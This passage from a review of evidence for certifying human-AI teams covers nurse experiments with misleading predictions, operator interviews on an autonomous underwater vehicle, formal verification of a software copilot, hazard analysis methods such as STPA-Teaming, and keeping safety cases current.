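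*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of empirical studies, notes that people may also rely on AI without trusting it, for instance because they obey authority. Scarcity and time pressure make people depend on it more. A remote agent with a queue of waiting cars might accept a doubtful suggestion for these reasons, and a better display wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

### Nurses with correct and misleading predictions

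*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an experiment by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University on what happens when a machine's output is sometimes badly wrong. About 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten real intensive care cases and rated their concern for the patient from 1 to 10. Accurate ratings would be high for patients heading for an emergency and low for the others.

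Participants worked without AI or with one of three kinds of help: a percentage predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, the patient's vital signs with the AI's annotations on the relevant data, or both.

Participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. If participants without AI rated their concern three points higher for emergencies than for other cases on average, a 60% improvement would widen that gap to 4.8 points. A 100% loss would close the gap, and a 120% loss would reverse it, so that participants worried slightly more about the stable patients than about those in danger.

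The algorithm struggled with some cases that the nurses had handled easily by themselves, so the two seemed to have complementary strengths. But misleading predictions led the nurses to get routine cases wrong as well.

This result shows a risk in using the interdependence analysis table. An analyst would probably colour both the algorithm and the nurse yellow and expect each to prevent some of the other's failures. This assumes that the second party can still judge well after seeing the first's answer, but many nurses in this experiment couldn't. A designer could reduce the risk by having the nurse record a rating before the prediction appears, though the nurse might still change it afterwards.

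Making the AI more observable by adding annotations to its predictions made no significant difference. Annotations alone had similar but weaker effects, both helpful and harmful. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) summarises the finding as showing that explanations don't consistently offset poor AI performance. In a randomised trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*) also found that misleading explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations gave no significant improvement over having none.

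Neither experiment tested coactive design. In the nursing study, the tool presented its answer and the nurse reacted, with little of the back-and-forth that coactive design is meant to support. A tool designed for interdependence might have shown nurses which kinds of case it usually got wrong. The experiments do show that explaining more of the machine's reasoning doesn't necessarily calibrate trust.

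Most of the participants were students, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show whether experience protects people. Morey, Rayo and Woods say that other studies have found no reliable link between years of experience and the ability to recover from AI mistakes. Researchers can score people's reliance on a machine only if they know which of its answers were right. That requirement is a problem in real clinical work but not in a study of old cases. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, which describes a simulation with safe and unsafe AI recommendations, acknowledges that treatment for sepsis arguably has no single right answer. A surprising recommendation may be dangerous or better than what the doctors would have done.

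Morey, Rayo and Woods conclude that evaluators should test people and AI together, and report separately what happens when the AI performs well, moderately and badly. They call this Joint Activity Testing. An average can hide the bad cases. For example, if a tool made people 60% better on nine cases in ten and 108% worse on the tenth, the average would still be an improvement of about 43%.

The three researchers are developing software for these tests, so they have an interest in promoting them. They admit that the tests are slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone. Their advice is still sound for certifiers, who can't tell from a machine's error rate how many errors the machine will cause an operator to make.

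### What potential operators of an underwater vehicle wanted

Researchers can also ask people what they would need to trust a machine. At the German Aerospace Center, Schmitz and Braun studied whether potential operators would accept the Modifiable Underwater Mothership (MUM), a large autonomous vehicle under development for long missions in places such as the sea beneath Arctic ice. The study, published in 2025, draws on interviews conducted between November 2022 and March 2023 with 21 potential operators who worked in areas such as marine research, offshore energy and ship safety. It did not test coactive design.

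The interviewees wanted to understand both the vehicle in general and its particular decisions. One thought that an operator should know the vehicle thoroughly, including its weak points. Another imagined it presenting a plan for the day that included the weather, the basis for its assessment that it could complete the mission, and the moments when it would request human supervision. In coactive terms, this message would provide both observability and predictability.

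They also wanted clear emergency procedures and training in how the vehicle would behave in an emergency. Other ships would need a warning and would have to be able to anticipate the vehicle's movements. This goes beyond the usual scope of coactive design, which concerns the parties to a joint activity, because the crew of a passing ferry, for example, isn't on the vehicle's team.

Interviewees also had requirements that had little to do with interaction, which even an excellent interface would not meet. Because nobody would be on board to make repairs, they wanted two or even three of each essential system, such as propulsion and navigation, and a vehicle that could reach a safe state after a fault. They asked for well-documented tests, including randomised scenarios and long-term studies, and for components already proven elsewhere. One wanted to be able to call the design team at any hour.

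Interviews like these record what people expect rather than what they do. The sample was small and wasn't meant to be representative, and the vehicle they discussed wasn't yet in service. One interviewee said that a mistake every week would shatter trust, but only a study of the vehicle in use could show whether that person would stop relying on it.

### Control where nobody can intervene

Many interviewees wanted to be able to intervene during a mission. One wanted an emergency stop that would work no matter how autonomous the vehicle was. Another thought the operator should be able to override any of the vehicle's programming, even if doing so destroyed the vehicle, just as a ship's officer may keep an engine running without oil pressure to avoid a collision.

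Under the ice, the operator may have no way to send such a command. One interviewee pointed out that people who want to monitor and intervene all the time can use a remotely operated vehicle with a cable, but a cable would give up much of what makes MUM useful. Some interviewees saw this conflict and still asked for extensive control. The interviewees' occupations didn't clearly explain why their views differed. One suggested that the amount of control should depend on the situation, with the vehicle free to act alone in open areas where it couldn't endanger anyone.

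The interviewee who wanted the emergency stop also described sending the vehicle out of communication range, and still felt in control because they had made the decision to send it. Someone who can refuse to launch a vehicle does have real power over it, but that power ends at launch and is worth little if the person doesn't understand what the vehicle can do.

Coactive design could help here by making designers analyse the mission with and without a communication link. The following table is an illustration based on the interviews, not a proposal by Schmitz and Braun:

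| What the operator wants | With a link | Without a link |
|---|---|---|
| To see what the vehicle is doing | Live status and reasons | A plan before launch and a full log afterwards |
| To know what it will do next | A message when the plan changes | Agreed responses to a list of emergencies |
| To be able to stop it | A stop command | Conditions for turning back, set before launch |

Without a link, the operator can influence the vehicle only before launch, much as IHMC's operators stored instructions in a robot for later use. These instructions can cover only situations that somebody has thought of. Several interviewees doubted that this would be enough, because conditions at sea vary endlessly and good seamanship depends partly on experience and intuition. In an interdependence table, the operator would be red (unable to help) as a supporter for everything that happens under the ice.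 The vehicle would therefore have to be reliable by itself.

A permanent link would create other difficulties. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous surface ships. People on shore monitor and support even the ships classed as fully autonomous, and the review finds that these people's unsafe actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. An operator who can intervene at any time may have to do so during one of these, with little time to work out what is happening.

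Responsibility makes the conflict worse. One interviewee didn't believe anyone would accept responsibility for a machine without complete control over it. If that is right, no operator would accept responsibility for a mission under the ice. The company would have to assign it differently, such as by making the operator answerable for the decision to launch and the manufacturer for what the vehicle does afterwards.

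### Where experiments and interviews agree

In both the experiments and the interviews, people liked automation they could still direct. Players in the 2012 game preferred an agent that took over the searching but left the plan to them, and the interviewees wanted an autonomous vehicle they could overrule. The interviewees also wanted the vehicle to show its plans, and participants in the 2022 rescue experiment trusted a robot more when it reported its actions. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of a decade of research on human-AI teams, likewise concludes that good teaming depends on interaction that helps people form accurate expectations and coordinate their actions.

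Both kinds of evidence also suggest that a machine can influence people without having authority over them. Most of the interviewees quoted on the subject would accept warnings from the vehicle but not a machine that overruled them. One was concerned that the way a system presents information can itself narrow an operator's choices. The nursing experiment supports this concern, because participants were free to ignore the percentage on the screen and it still greatly changed their judgement.

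The experiments and interviews are less consistent about how mistakes affect trust. One wrong forecast lowered trust in RescueBot by 0.56 to 1.13 points on a five-point scale, but a single correct forecast restored some of it. At least in a short game, trust was less fragile than the interviewee who spoke of weekly mistakes expected.

The most important disagreement between the interviews and the experiments is about explanations. Interviewees thought that an operator who has to take responsibility must be able to understand how the vehicle reaches its decisions. But the nursing and medical students had explanations or annotations and were still misled. A manufacturer could therefore give operators the explanations they ask for without making them better at catching errors.

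An experiment with potential MUM operators could test this at the one point where they would always have control. Researchers could show them a series of mission plans, some with a hidden flaw, such as too little fuel to return from under the ice. Half of the operators would also see the vehicle's reasons for each plan. The researchers would count how many flawed missions each group stopped and how many sound ones it approved.

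## Evidence from formal models, hazard analysis and safety cases

A trial that counted how many flawed mission plans operators stop would give a success rate for the plans tested, but assessors also have to judge situations that nobody has tried. For those, engineers offer models, proofs, lists of hazards and written arguments, which an assessor can read step by step and dispute. The methods for producing this evidence developed largely separately from coactive design. They use their own diagrams and notations, and share its aims to different degrees.

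Neogi and colleagues summarise three studies that NASA funded between 2021 and 2024, in a programme on aircraft that give people and machines unfamiliar roles. One was on small delivery drones with remote operators, one was on a passenger aircraft with a human pilot and a software copilot, and one was on air taxis in busy city airspace.

### Simulating who monitors what

Amy Pritchett's group at Penn State simulated a day of cookie deliveries by drone. Five electric aircraft flew 30 missions, or 60 flights, under remote operators who couldn't see them. The group gave one aircraft a failing battery. Unless somebody noticed, it would eventually take off with too little energy to finish its flight.

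The simulation represents the operation as a set of actions, each with the information it requires and any limits on its timing. The researchers assign the actions to people and machines, and specify separately who is responsible for each result. Where one party has authority for an action and another is responsible for its result, the software adds a monitoring task for the responsible party. It then calculates how busy everyone is, how much information they must exchange, and how often the monitoring detects the bad battery or raises a false alarm.

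Neogi and colleagues tried basic, full and extended forms of monitoring, and none was perfect. Accuracy depended heavily on who had which information and when the check took place. Monitoring also added work, and busy agents put it off until it was too late. Checks are easy to postpone because a late delivery has immediate consequences, while nobody notices a skipped check as long as the battery is fine. Airlines address this through crew resource management, teamwork training that makes cross-checking an explicit duty. The group thinks new kinds of operation may need something similar.

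The study did not use coactive design, but its simulation can show whether an operator with several other flights to look after would check a battery in time. The interdependence analysis table lacks this information, though it might rate the operator as able to do the check. The researchers set each agent's abilities and task limits in advance, including how forgetful the simulated operators were, so a delivery company couldn't use the detection rates as a forecast for its own staff.

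### Proving that a team has a property

Collins Aerospace worked with the Florida Institute of Technology and Soar Technologies from February 2021 to March 2023. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes a model of a pilot and a software copilot in a simulated AW609, a tiltrotor aircraft. The model's rules for working together come from crew resource management. The copilot gives information and waits for an acknowledgement, and the pilot makes the final decision.

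In one scenario, tall buildings make the GPS position unreliable. The aircraft also has a laser scanner (lidar) and an inertial unit that measures its motion. The copilot notices that the GPS readings conflict with those from the other two sensors and tells the pilot, who agrees or disagrees that GPS is unreliable. In the other scenario, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad. The pilot calls off the landing, and the copilot suggests another site and explains its choice.

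The method has four main steps:

1. Engineers draw the system as a set of components and show what information passes between them. The pilot is one of the components.
2. They write a contract for each component, setting out what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs.
3. A program checks whether the contracts together imply a property of the whole team. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, and it saves engineers from having to analyse every detail of the system at once.
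4. A second program, called a model checker, tests whether the copilot software keeps to its own contract. It searches through the states the software can reach, and if it finds one that breaks a rule, it shows the steps that led there.

One of the simpler properties is that the copilot never rates exactly one sensor as reliable. A sensor counts as reliable if its position reading is close enough to that of at least one other sensor. Closeness is mutual, so if GPS is close to the lidar, both count as reliable. The number of reliable sensors must therefore be zero, two or three. This is certain within the model, but two sensors could still be wrong in the same way. Both would then count as reliable, and the copilot would reject the correct one.

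Bhattacharyya and colleagues also proved that if the pilot disagrees that the active sensor is unreliable, the aircraft keeps using it. This property guarantees the pilot's authority even when the pilot is wrong. The equivalent for the Austin car would be a proof that the car always obeys the remote agent's "No". An assessor therefore has to check what a property guarantees before being reassured by its proof.

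The researchers list nine mistakes that the work found, of which five were in the copilot's design, two in the translation of its software for the model checker, one in its requirements and one in what they expected of the pilot. For example, the copilot could recommend a new sensor without checking that it was reliable, although its contract required the check. In another case, a rule covered throttle settings above and below 0.9 but not exactly 0.9, so the throttle went past its maximum of 1.0.

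The most worrying mistake was a wrongly declared variable, which made the model checker confirm properties that were false. The researchers became suspicious because the proofs succeeded immediately. An assessor who saw only a list of successful checks would have had no sign of the error. An easy safeguard would be to include a few properties that should fail and check that they do.

There was also a gap between the two halves of the proof, because the researchers had developed the copilot software and the team model in parallel and the two didn't quite match. For instance, the copilot recommends a sensor in the team model, but the software had no such concept. The researchers therefore checked the nearest equivalent of each requirement, and they advise future teams to build the software from the model.

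CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, an undated project summary from the US Naval Postgraduate School, states that no method yet links the desired properties of a whole system to requirements that engineers can formally verify, particularly for human-machine teams. That now looks too strong, because the Collins study largely makes this link for two scenarios. But the mismatch between model and software shows why the link is hard to make even for a small example.

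### The pilot in the model

Under the pilot's contract, whenever the copilot reports an unreliable sensor, the pilot agrees or disagrees one time step later. Bhattacharyya and colleagues put the pilot's "requirements" in quotation marks because nobody can specify a human's behavior, so these requirements are predictions of what a pilot will do.

Suppose GPS is the active sensor and becomes unreliable, but the pilot is talking to air traffic control and doesn't answer the copilot. The aircraft keeps using GPS, because the copilot switches sensors only if the pilot agrees. The researchers proved that the aircraft uses an unreliable sensor only if the pilot has disagreed, the fault has just appeared, or there was no reliable sensor to switch to. This flight violates that property because the proof, though correct, doesn't apply when the pilot doesn't answer.

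Such flights might be common. If a pilot answers 98% of alerts in time, and the alerts are independent, the chance of answering 50 in a row is only about 36% (0.98⁵⁰). In nearly two out of three series of 50 alerts, the pilot would fail to answer at least one in time, and the proof's assumption would be false. Most of these failures might do no harm, but an assessor would need evidence beyond the proof to show that.

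Davis reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the team later returned to this problem, using a fault-analysis tool to examine cases such as a delayed response from the pilot. Engineers can use this analysis to find which properties still hold when the pilot responds late, but they need data from real pilots to learn how often that happens.

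Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest supporting an assumption about the pilot either by testing it with people in a simulator or by making the interface enforce it. For example, if the model assumes that pilots abort a landing only during the landing phase, the display can grey out the abort button at all other times. Analysts can then verify how the display behaves, which is much easier than verifying how pilots behave. However, the most important assumptions are usually about whether a person will notice and understand something, which an interface cannot enforce.

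Like coactive design, the Collins method treats the person as part of the system. It doesn't use the interdependence analysis table or help designers decide what the pilot and copilot should do for each other. Designers have to make that decision before they can write the contracts.

### Looking for hazards in shared control

A proof also can't cover a danger missing from the model, so a model-based safety check may pass because designers left out a dangerous scenario. Cody Fleming's group at Iowa State, which worked on the same project as Penn State, concentrated on this problem.

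The Iowa State group built STPA+ on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a form of hazard analysis that treats accidents as failures of control. In STPA, analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then diagram who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. For each control action, they work out when taking, omitting or mistiming it would be dangerous, and why a controller might do so. Analysts use STPA+ to look for three reasons why a model may omit a dangerous scenario: the designers defined the safety constraints wrongly, put the wrong limits on the model of the process, or designed a controller badly. They can then repair the model before anyone tries to prove things about it.

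The MIT team, under Nancy Leveson, extended STPA to controllers that work together. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining collaborative control interactions using systems theory*, first set out a framework for describing how such controllers interact. It covers seven kinds of structural feature, such as who reports to whom, and nine things that can happen in collaboration, such as sharing authority, handing it over, or members joining and leaving. The team applied it to 101 interactions in aerospace systems. According to Neogi and colleagues, systems not yet in service tended to have more of these complex interactions than those already flying. The team found most of its examples while reading research on teaming, so the sample may not be typical. If the trend is real, assessors will soon face harder cases than those they know.

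Kopeikin's doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, developed this into a method called STPA-Teaming, which looks for dangerous combinations of actions. For example, suppose a pilot flies alongside a drone, and either of them can order both aircraft to turn away from other traffic. Either one can safely give no order if the other gives one, but it is dangerous if each leaves the order to the other or if they order turns in different directions. An analyst who examined the pilot and the drone separately could easily miss both dangerous cases.

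Just 12 actions, each either taken or not, give 4,096 (2¹²) possible combinations. STPA-Teaming keeps this manageable by starting with broad categories of action, then using an algorithm to help refine the dangerous ones and discard the rest. Kopeikin also links the results to decisions about the system's architecture, so an assessor can see which decision created a hazard. Analysts still need rules of thumb to turn a dangerous combination into a new scenario, so the method can't guarantee a complete list of scenarios.

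Both STPA-Teaming and coactive design focus on the relationship between the parties. Designers use coactive design mainly to find ways the parties can help each other, and STPA-Teaming to find ways they can cause harm together. A design team would benefit from using both, since each new way of helping creates new combinations of actions to check.

Norwegian researchers have used a related method, STPA-Coordination, on real operators. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) examines a five-day course that certifies people to operate up to three military drones at once. Trainees spend a day and a half in the classroom, a day in a simulator and two and a half days flying, and alternate between directing the mission and looking after the aircraft. The method checks nine elements of coordination, including predictability,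 which is also part of coactive design.

The researchers found that trainees sometimes couldn't tell whether a message from their partner was an order or a suggestion, particularly after swapping roles. When several drones were flying, alerts such as "new detection" could overwhelm the trainees. Trainees were also unsure which sensor the drones would prioritize and whether a drone would continue with its task. The researchers recommended changes to both the interface and the training, such as clearer signs of who is in command.

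Stensrud and colleagues say that their method made the analysis more complete than less structured approaches could, but they didn't have a second group analyse the same course in another way. The detailed results come from two sessions on one day, and high winds interrupted the first. Even so, an assessor could use this evidence directly, because it identifies specific confusions that a later course or interface could be designed to remove. It also shows that certifying operators can reveal faults in the equipment.

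### One interaction, step by step

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn propose a simpler method in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (December 2025). "Left shifting" means doing safety work earlier in a project. They examine each point where information passes between person and machine, and ask how that exchange could fail.

Their example is an imaginary airport where an AI tool advises air traffic controllers on the order in which aircraft should land. It draws on a real incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to let an aircraft with a fuel emergency land sooner. In the example, an aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing, and the analysis goes as follows:

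1. The analysts draw what the controller and the tool do, side by side. Each observes the situation, makes sense of it, decides and acts.
2. They mark every arrow that crosses from one side to the other. One such arrow runs from the tool's recommendation of a new landing order to the controller's reading of it.
3. They choose a general type of failure from a list. Here it is that the person can't understand the output in time.
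4. They make it specific to the task. The controller can't make sense of the recommended landing order.
5. They trace the causes and effects of the failure through the diagram.

At first, the controller loses time and gains nothing from the tool. If this keeps happening, the controller may start to ignore the tool even when it is right, which Larwood and colleagues call disuse, or accept its advice without understanding it, which they call misuse. The cause may be that the tool is receiving unusual data, close to the limits of what its designers planned for, or that its recommendation keeps changing in response to tiny changes in the data.

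To illustrate the second cause, suppose the tool predicts that two aircraft will reach the runway ten seconds apart, and its estimates shift by up to 15 seconds at each update. It could reverse their order repeatedly. A common remedy is to make the tool keep its current order unless a new one is clearly better, for example by at least a minute. In coactive design, this creates a new need for observability, because the controller needs to know that the tool is holding back small changes, one of which might matter to an aircraft that is short of fuel.

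The framework gives analysts two sets of questions for identifying possible failures. One set concerns the machine's output, such as how accurate it is, whether its errors follow a pattern, and whether it includes an estimate of uncertainty. The other concerns whether people use the output as the designers intended, use it for something else, abuse it or ignore it. Larwood and colleagues don't claim that the questions are exhaustive, and they let each project choose how to trace causes and effects. Their airport example shows how the framework works but doesn't test whether it finds more hazards than existing methods.

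Like coactive design, the framework concentrates on what passes between person and machine. The main difference is that it starts from exchanges that are already in the diagram. If the designers have given the controller no way to tell the tool about a fuel emergency, the diagram has no arrow for that exchange, and so analysts have no failure to analyse. An interdependence analysis table could reveal the missing exchange, because designers filling it in have to ask how each party could support the other. They could then add the arrow and examine how the exchange might fail.

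### Safety cases that change with use

Models and hazard lists usually reach an assessor as part of a safety case, which can become wrong even if nobody edits it. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, pointed out that new regulations, new evidence and design changes can all challenge the argument during a system's life, and that many engineers had difficulty keeping up. Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, observe that most guidance still concentrates on the design stage and that current practice handles safety in operation much less well.

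Assumptions about people are especially likely to go wrong in this way. In *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025) propose a way to record and check these assumptions throughout a system's life. They prepared the paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium in February 2026. Woods also worked on the nursing experiment, and IJtsma had earlier worked with Pritchett on simulating mismatches between authority and responsibility.

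Designers or evaluators use two diagrams, the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram, to examine how design features help people anticipate what the machine will do and control it in a variety of scenarios. From these diagrams they derive claims about human interaction, and they document the conditions under which the underlying assumptions hold. They repeat the process regularly during the system's life to update the evidence in the safety case, and also between these regular updates to look for signs that the case needs revising.

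A record for a remote agent who advises driverless cars might look like this. The details are invented, and the layout isn't taken from the paper.

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Agents can tell whether a school bus's signals are active |
| Conditions | Daylight, three seconds of video, no other car waiting for an answer |
| Evidence | A trial in which agents answered prompts with known answers |
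| Planned review | Every software release that changes the prompt or the video |
| Reason for an earlier review | Agents and cameras disagree more often than in the trial |

The most useful entry is the one for conditions, because it lets an assessor see at once when the evidence no longer applies.

Anticipation and control are close to what coactive design calls predictability and directability, so this process shares coactive design's aims more fully than the proofs do. It is still a separate method, because Post and colleagues focus on whether claims about a design are true and remain true, not on deriving requirements.

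### York's guidance and the Dutch framework

The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed instructions for writing a safety case for an autonomous system. It revises a document that York first issued in 2022 and has eight stages, from defining where the system will operate to verifying that it meets its safety requirements. Each stage ends with a template for part of the argument, which engineers fill in with their own claims and evidence.

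Engineers have to show both that the system is safe under the conditions they designed it for and that it remains safe outside them, including when a person takes control. They also have to describe the design conditions in enough detail. For an office robot, for example, listing "walls" isn't enough, because a laser scanner may not detect a glass one. Similarly, "a trained operator" may be too vague if the evidence comes from operators who each supervised a single vehicle.

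SACE allows for capabilities that people and machines share, and requires a clear definition of who is responsible for what, though it doesn't use coactive design to produce that definition. The top claim in its template is that the system is safe throughout its operational life, but the guidance covers only the work engineers do before the system enters service. The process from Post and colleagues addresses the period after that, so an engineer could use SACE to build the safety argument and this process to keep the argument's claims about people up to date.

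*Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) presents a framework from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) intended to get designers thinking about certification from the earliest stages. Designers repeat its seven-step cycle as the technology matures. In each cycle, they assess the design in critical scenarios against ten areas: safety, resilience, security, human factors, accountability, responsibility, liability, efficiency, social sustainability and environmental sustainability. They then either improve the design or move on to a more mature version.

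The framework and the interdependence analysis table both use colours, but with different meanings. In the framework, green means acceptable, red means unacceptable, and orange means tolerable if other areas make up for it. In the table, orange means that the performer can't do the job without help. An engineer who copied colours from the table to the framework could record a necessary relationship as a tolerable weakness.

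The framework's breadth is useful because a change that helps in one area often harms another. For instance, asking a controller to confirm every recommendation might improve safety but make the tool too slow to be worth having. Stroeve and colleagues show how to apply the framework to an AI tool that helps controllers sequence aircraft, much like the one at Larwood's imaginary airport. They acknowledge that the lessons so far are qualitative, because comparable systems are still in development. They also exclude generative AI and adaptive systems, whose assessments are the hardest to keep up to date.

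Projects that have such guidance don't always study the people involved. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, York researchers Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 projects that their own assurance programme had supported, in fields from healthcare to mining. Only one, on AI for ambulance calls, had used a method for understanding the wider working environment. Its researchers observed and interviewed staff to find out how people, tasks, tools and the organisation affected each other. Another project, on drivers who take over from automated cars, described its framework as human-centred because it predicted how drivers would behave. The reviewers disagreed because the project had mainly developed an algorithm.

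### Where an interdependence table would fit

An interdependence analysis table could help with several parts of a SACE-style safety case. This is a suggestion, as nobody appears to have tried it.

| Part of the safety case | What the table could supply | What would remain unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Shared capabilities | Who performs each task and who can support it | That people and machines perform as rated |
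| Safety requirements | What each party must observe, predict and direct | That the list is complete and demanding enough |
| Operation outside the planned conditions | Tasks that a person could take over | That the person notices in time and is ready |

In the airport example, the controller might be the performer for deciding which aircraft lands first, with the tool as supporter. This row would lead to a requirement that the controller can understand the tool's recommendation. To make the requirement testable, the designers would have to add a time limit, such as ten seconds. They could then write it as a contract, prove that the team meets its targets if the controller stays within the limit, and measure how long real controllers take. The table leads to the requirement but doesn't provide evidence for any of the later steps.

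SACE also requires engineers to justify their confidence in the material they use at certain points in the argument. For example, they must argue that their list of hazards is adequate. The table would need the same kind of justification, including a record of who chose the ratings, what data they used and whether other analysts agreed. Without it, assessors could mistake an expert's opinion in a coloured cell for a result.

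The table could be just as useful for finding gaps in someone else's argument. If a safety case relies on a person to correct the machine, the assessor can look for the row that lists that person as a supporter. If there is no such row, or the supporter is marked red, the argument has a serious problem.

### When ratings go out of date

Each colour in an interdependence analysis describes a person or machine at one moment. Designers are supposed to reassess the colours after each change, and *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* describes this evaluation as a combination of human feedback and performance analysis. That works while the designers are still building the system, but once it is in service, the manufacturer may update the software every few weeks, long after the people who chose the colours have moved to other projects.

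An update to one component can also make a person's rating wrong. Suppose a new version of the landing tool makes a serious error once a year instead of once a week. The tool's rating improves, but the controller now gets far less practice at catching its errors and may become worse at it. Engineers who review only the rows for the updated component would miss that the controller's rating as a supporter is out of date.

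Software that learns in service is harder still. The Collins team's copilot learned how large a disagreement between sensors had to be before a pilot wanted to hear about it. The team trained it by rewarding or penalising its alerts according to a scripted pilot's responses, and its learned preferences settled after about 35 of 50 trials. Neogi and colleagues report that the result depended on the starting values and that deciding when to stop training was largely a matter of judgement. The copilot raised fewer false alarms when it could learn separate preferences for different types of error and phases of flight.

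Davis reports that the team proved all of the copilot's requirements again with the learning function included. This is encouraging, because it shows that a proof can survive learning if it holds for every value the software might learn. But the requirements concerned matters such as who decides to change sensors, and a copilot could satisfy them all while giving its warnings too late. A real pilot could also teach it bad habits. If one pilot trained it not to report small errors, the next pilot to fly that aircraft would find it less predictable than the table indicates, although neither that pilot nor the copilot's original program had changed.

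A manufacturer can limit the damage in several ways. It can freeze the learned values and treat each new set as an update that needs approval. It can restrict the values to a range that engineers have tested throughout. Or it can let the software continue to learn and watch for changes in performance, which takes more data than one might expect.

Suppose that a machine gives wrong answers in 2% of cases when analysts rate it, and an update raises this to 5%. If the manufacturer checks 100 cases and starts a review when it finds six or more errors, false alarms would be rare, but it would detect the change only about 38% of the time. With 500 cases and a threshold of 18 or more errors, it would detect the change about 94% of the time, with about as few false alarms. Collecting 500 cases would take about a working day for a task that comes up every minute. For a rare emergency it could take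 decades, so the manufacturer would have to use simulated cases.

The manufacturer also has to know which answers were wrong. If a car drives past a school bus on an agent's advice, it doesn't record an error unless its software or a person detects that the bus's signals were on. The manufacturer could slip prompts with known answers into the agents' normal work. This would show how well the agents perform on an ordinary shift, with the current software and number of cars, and the results could go straight into the safety case.
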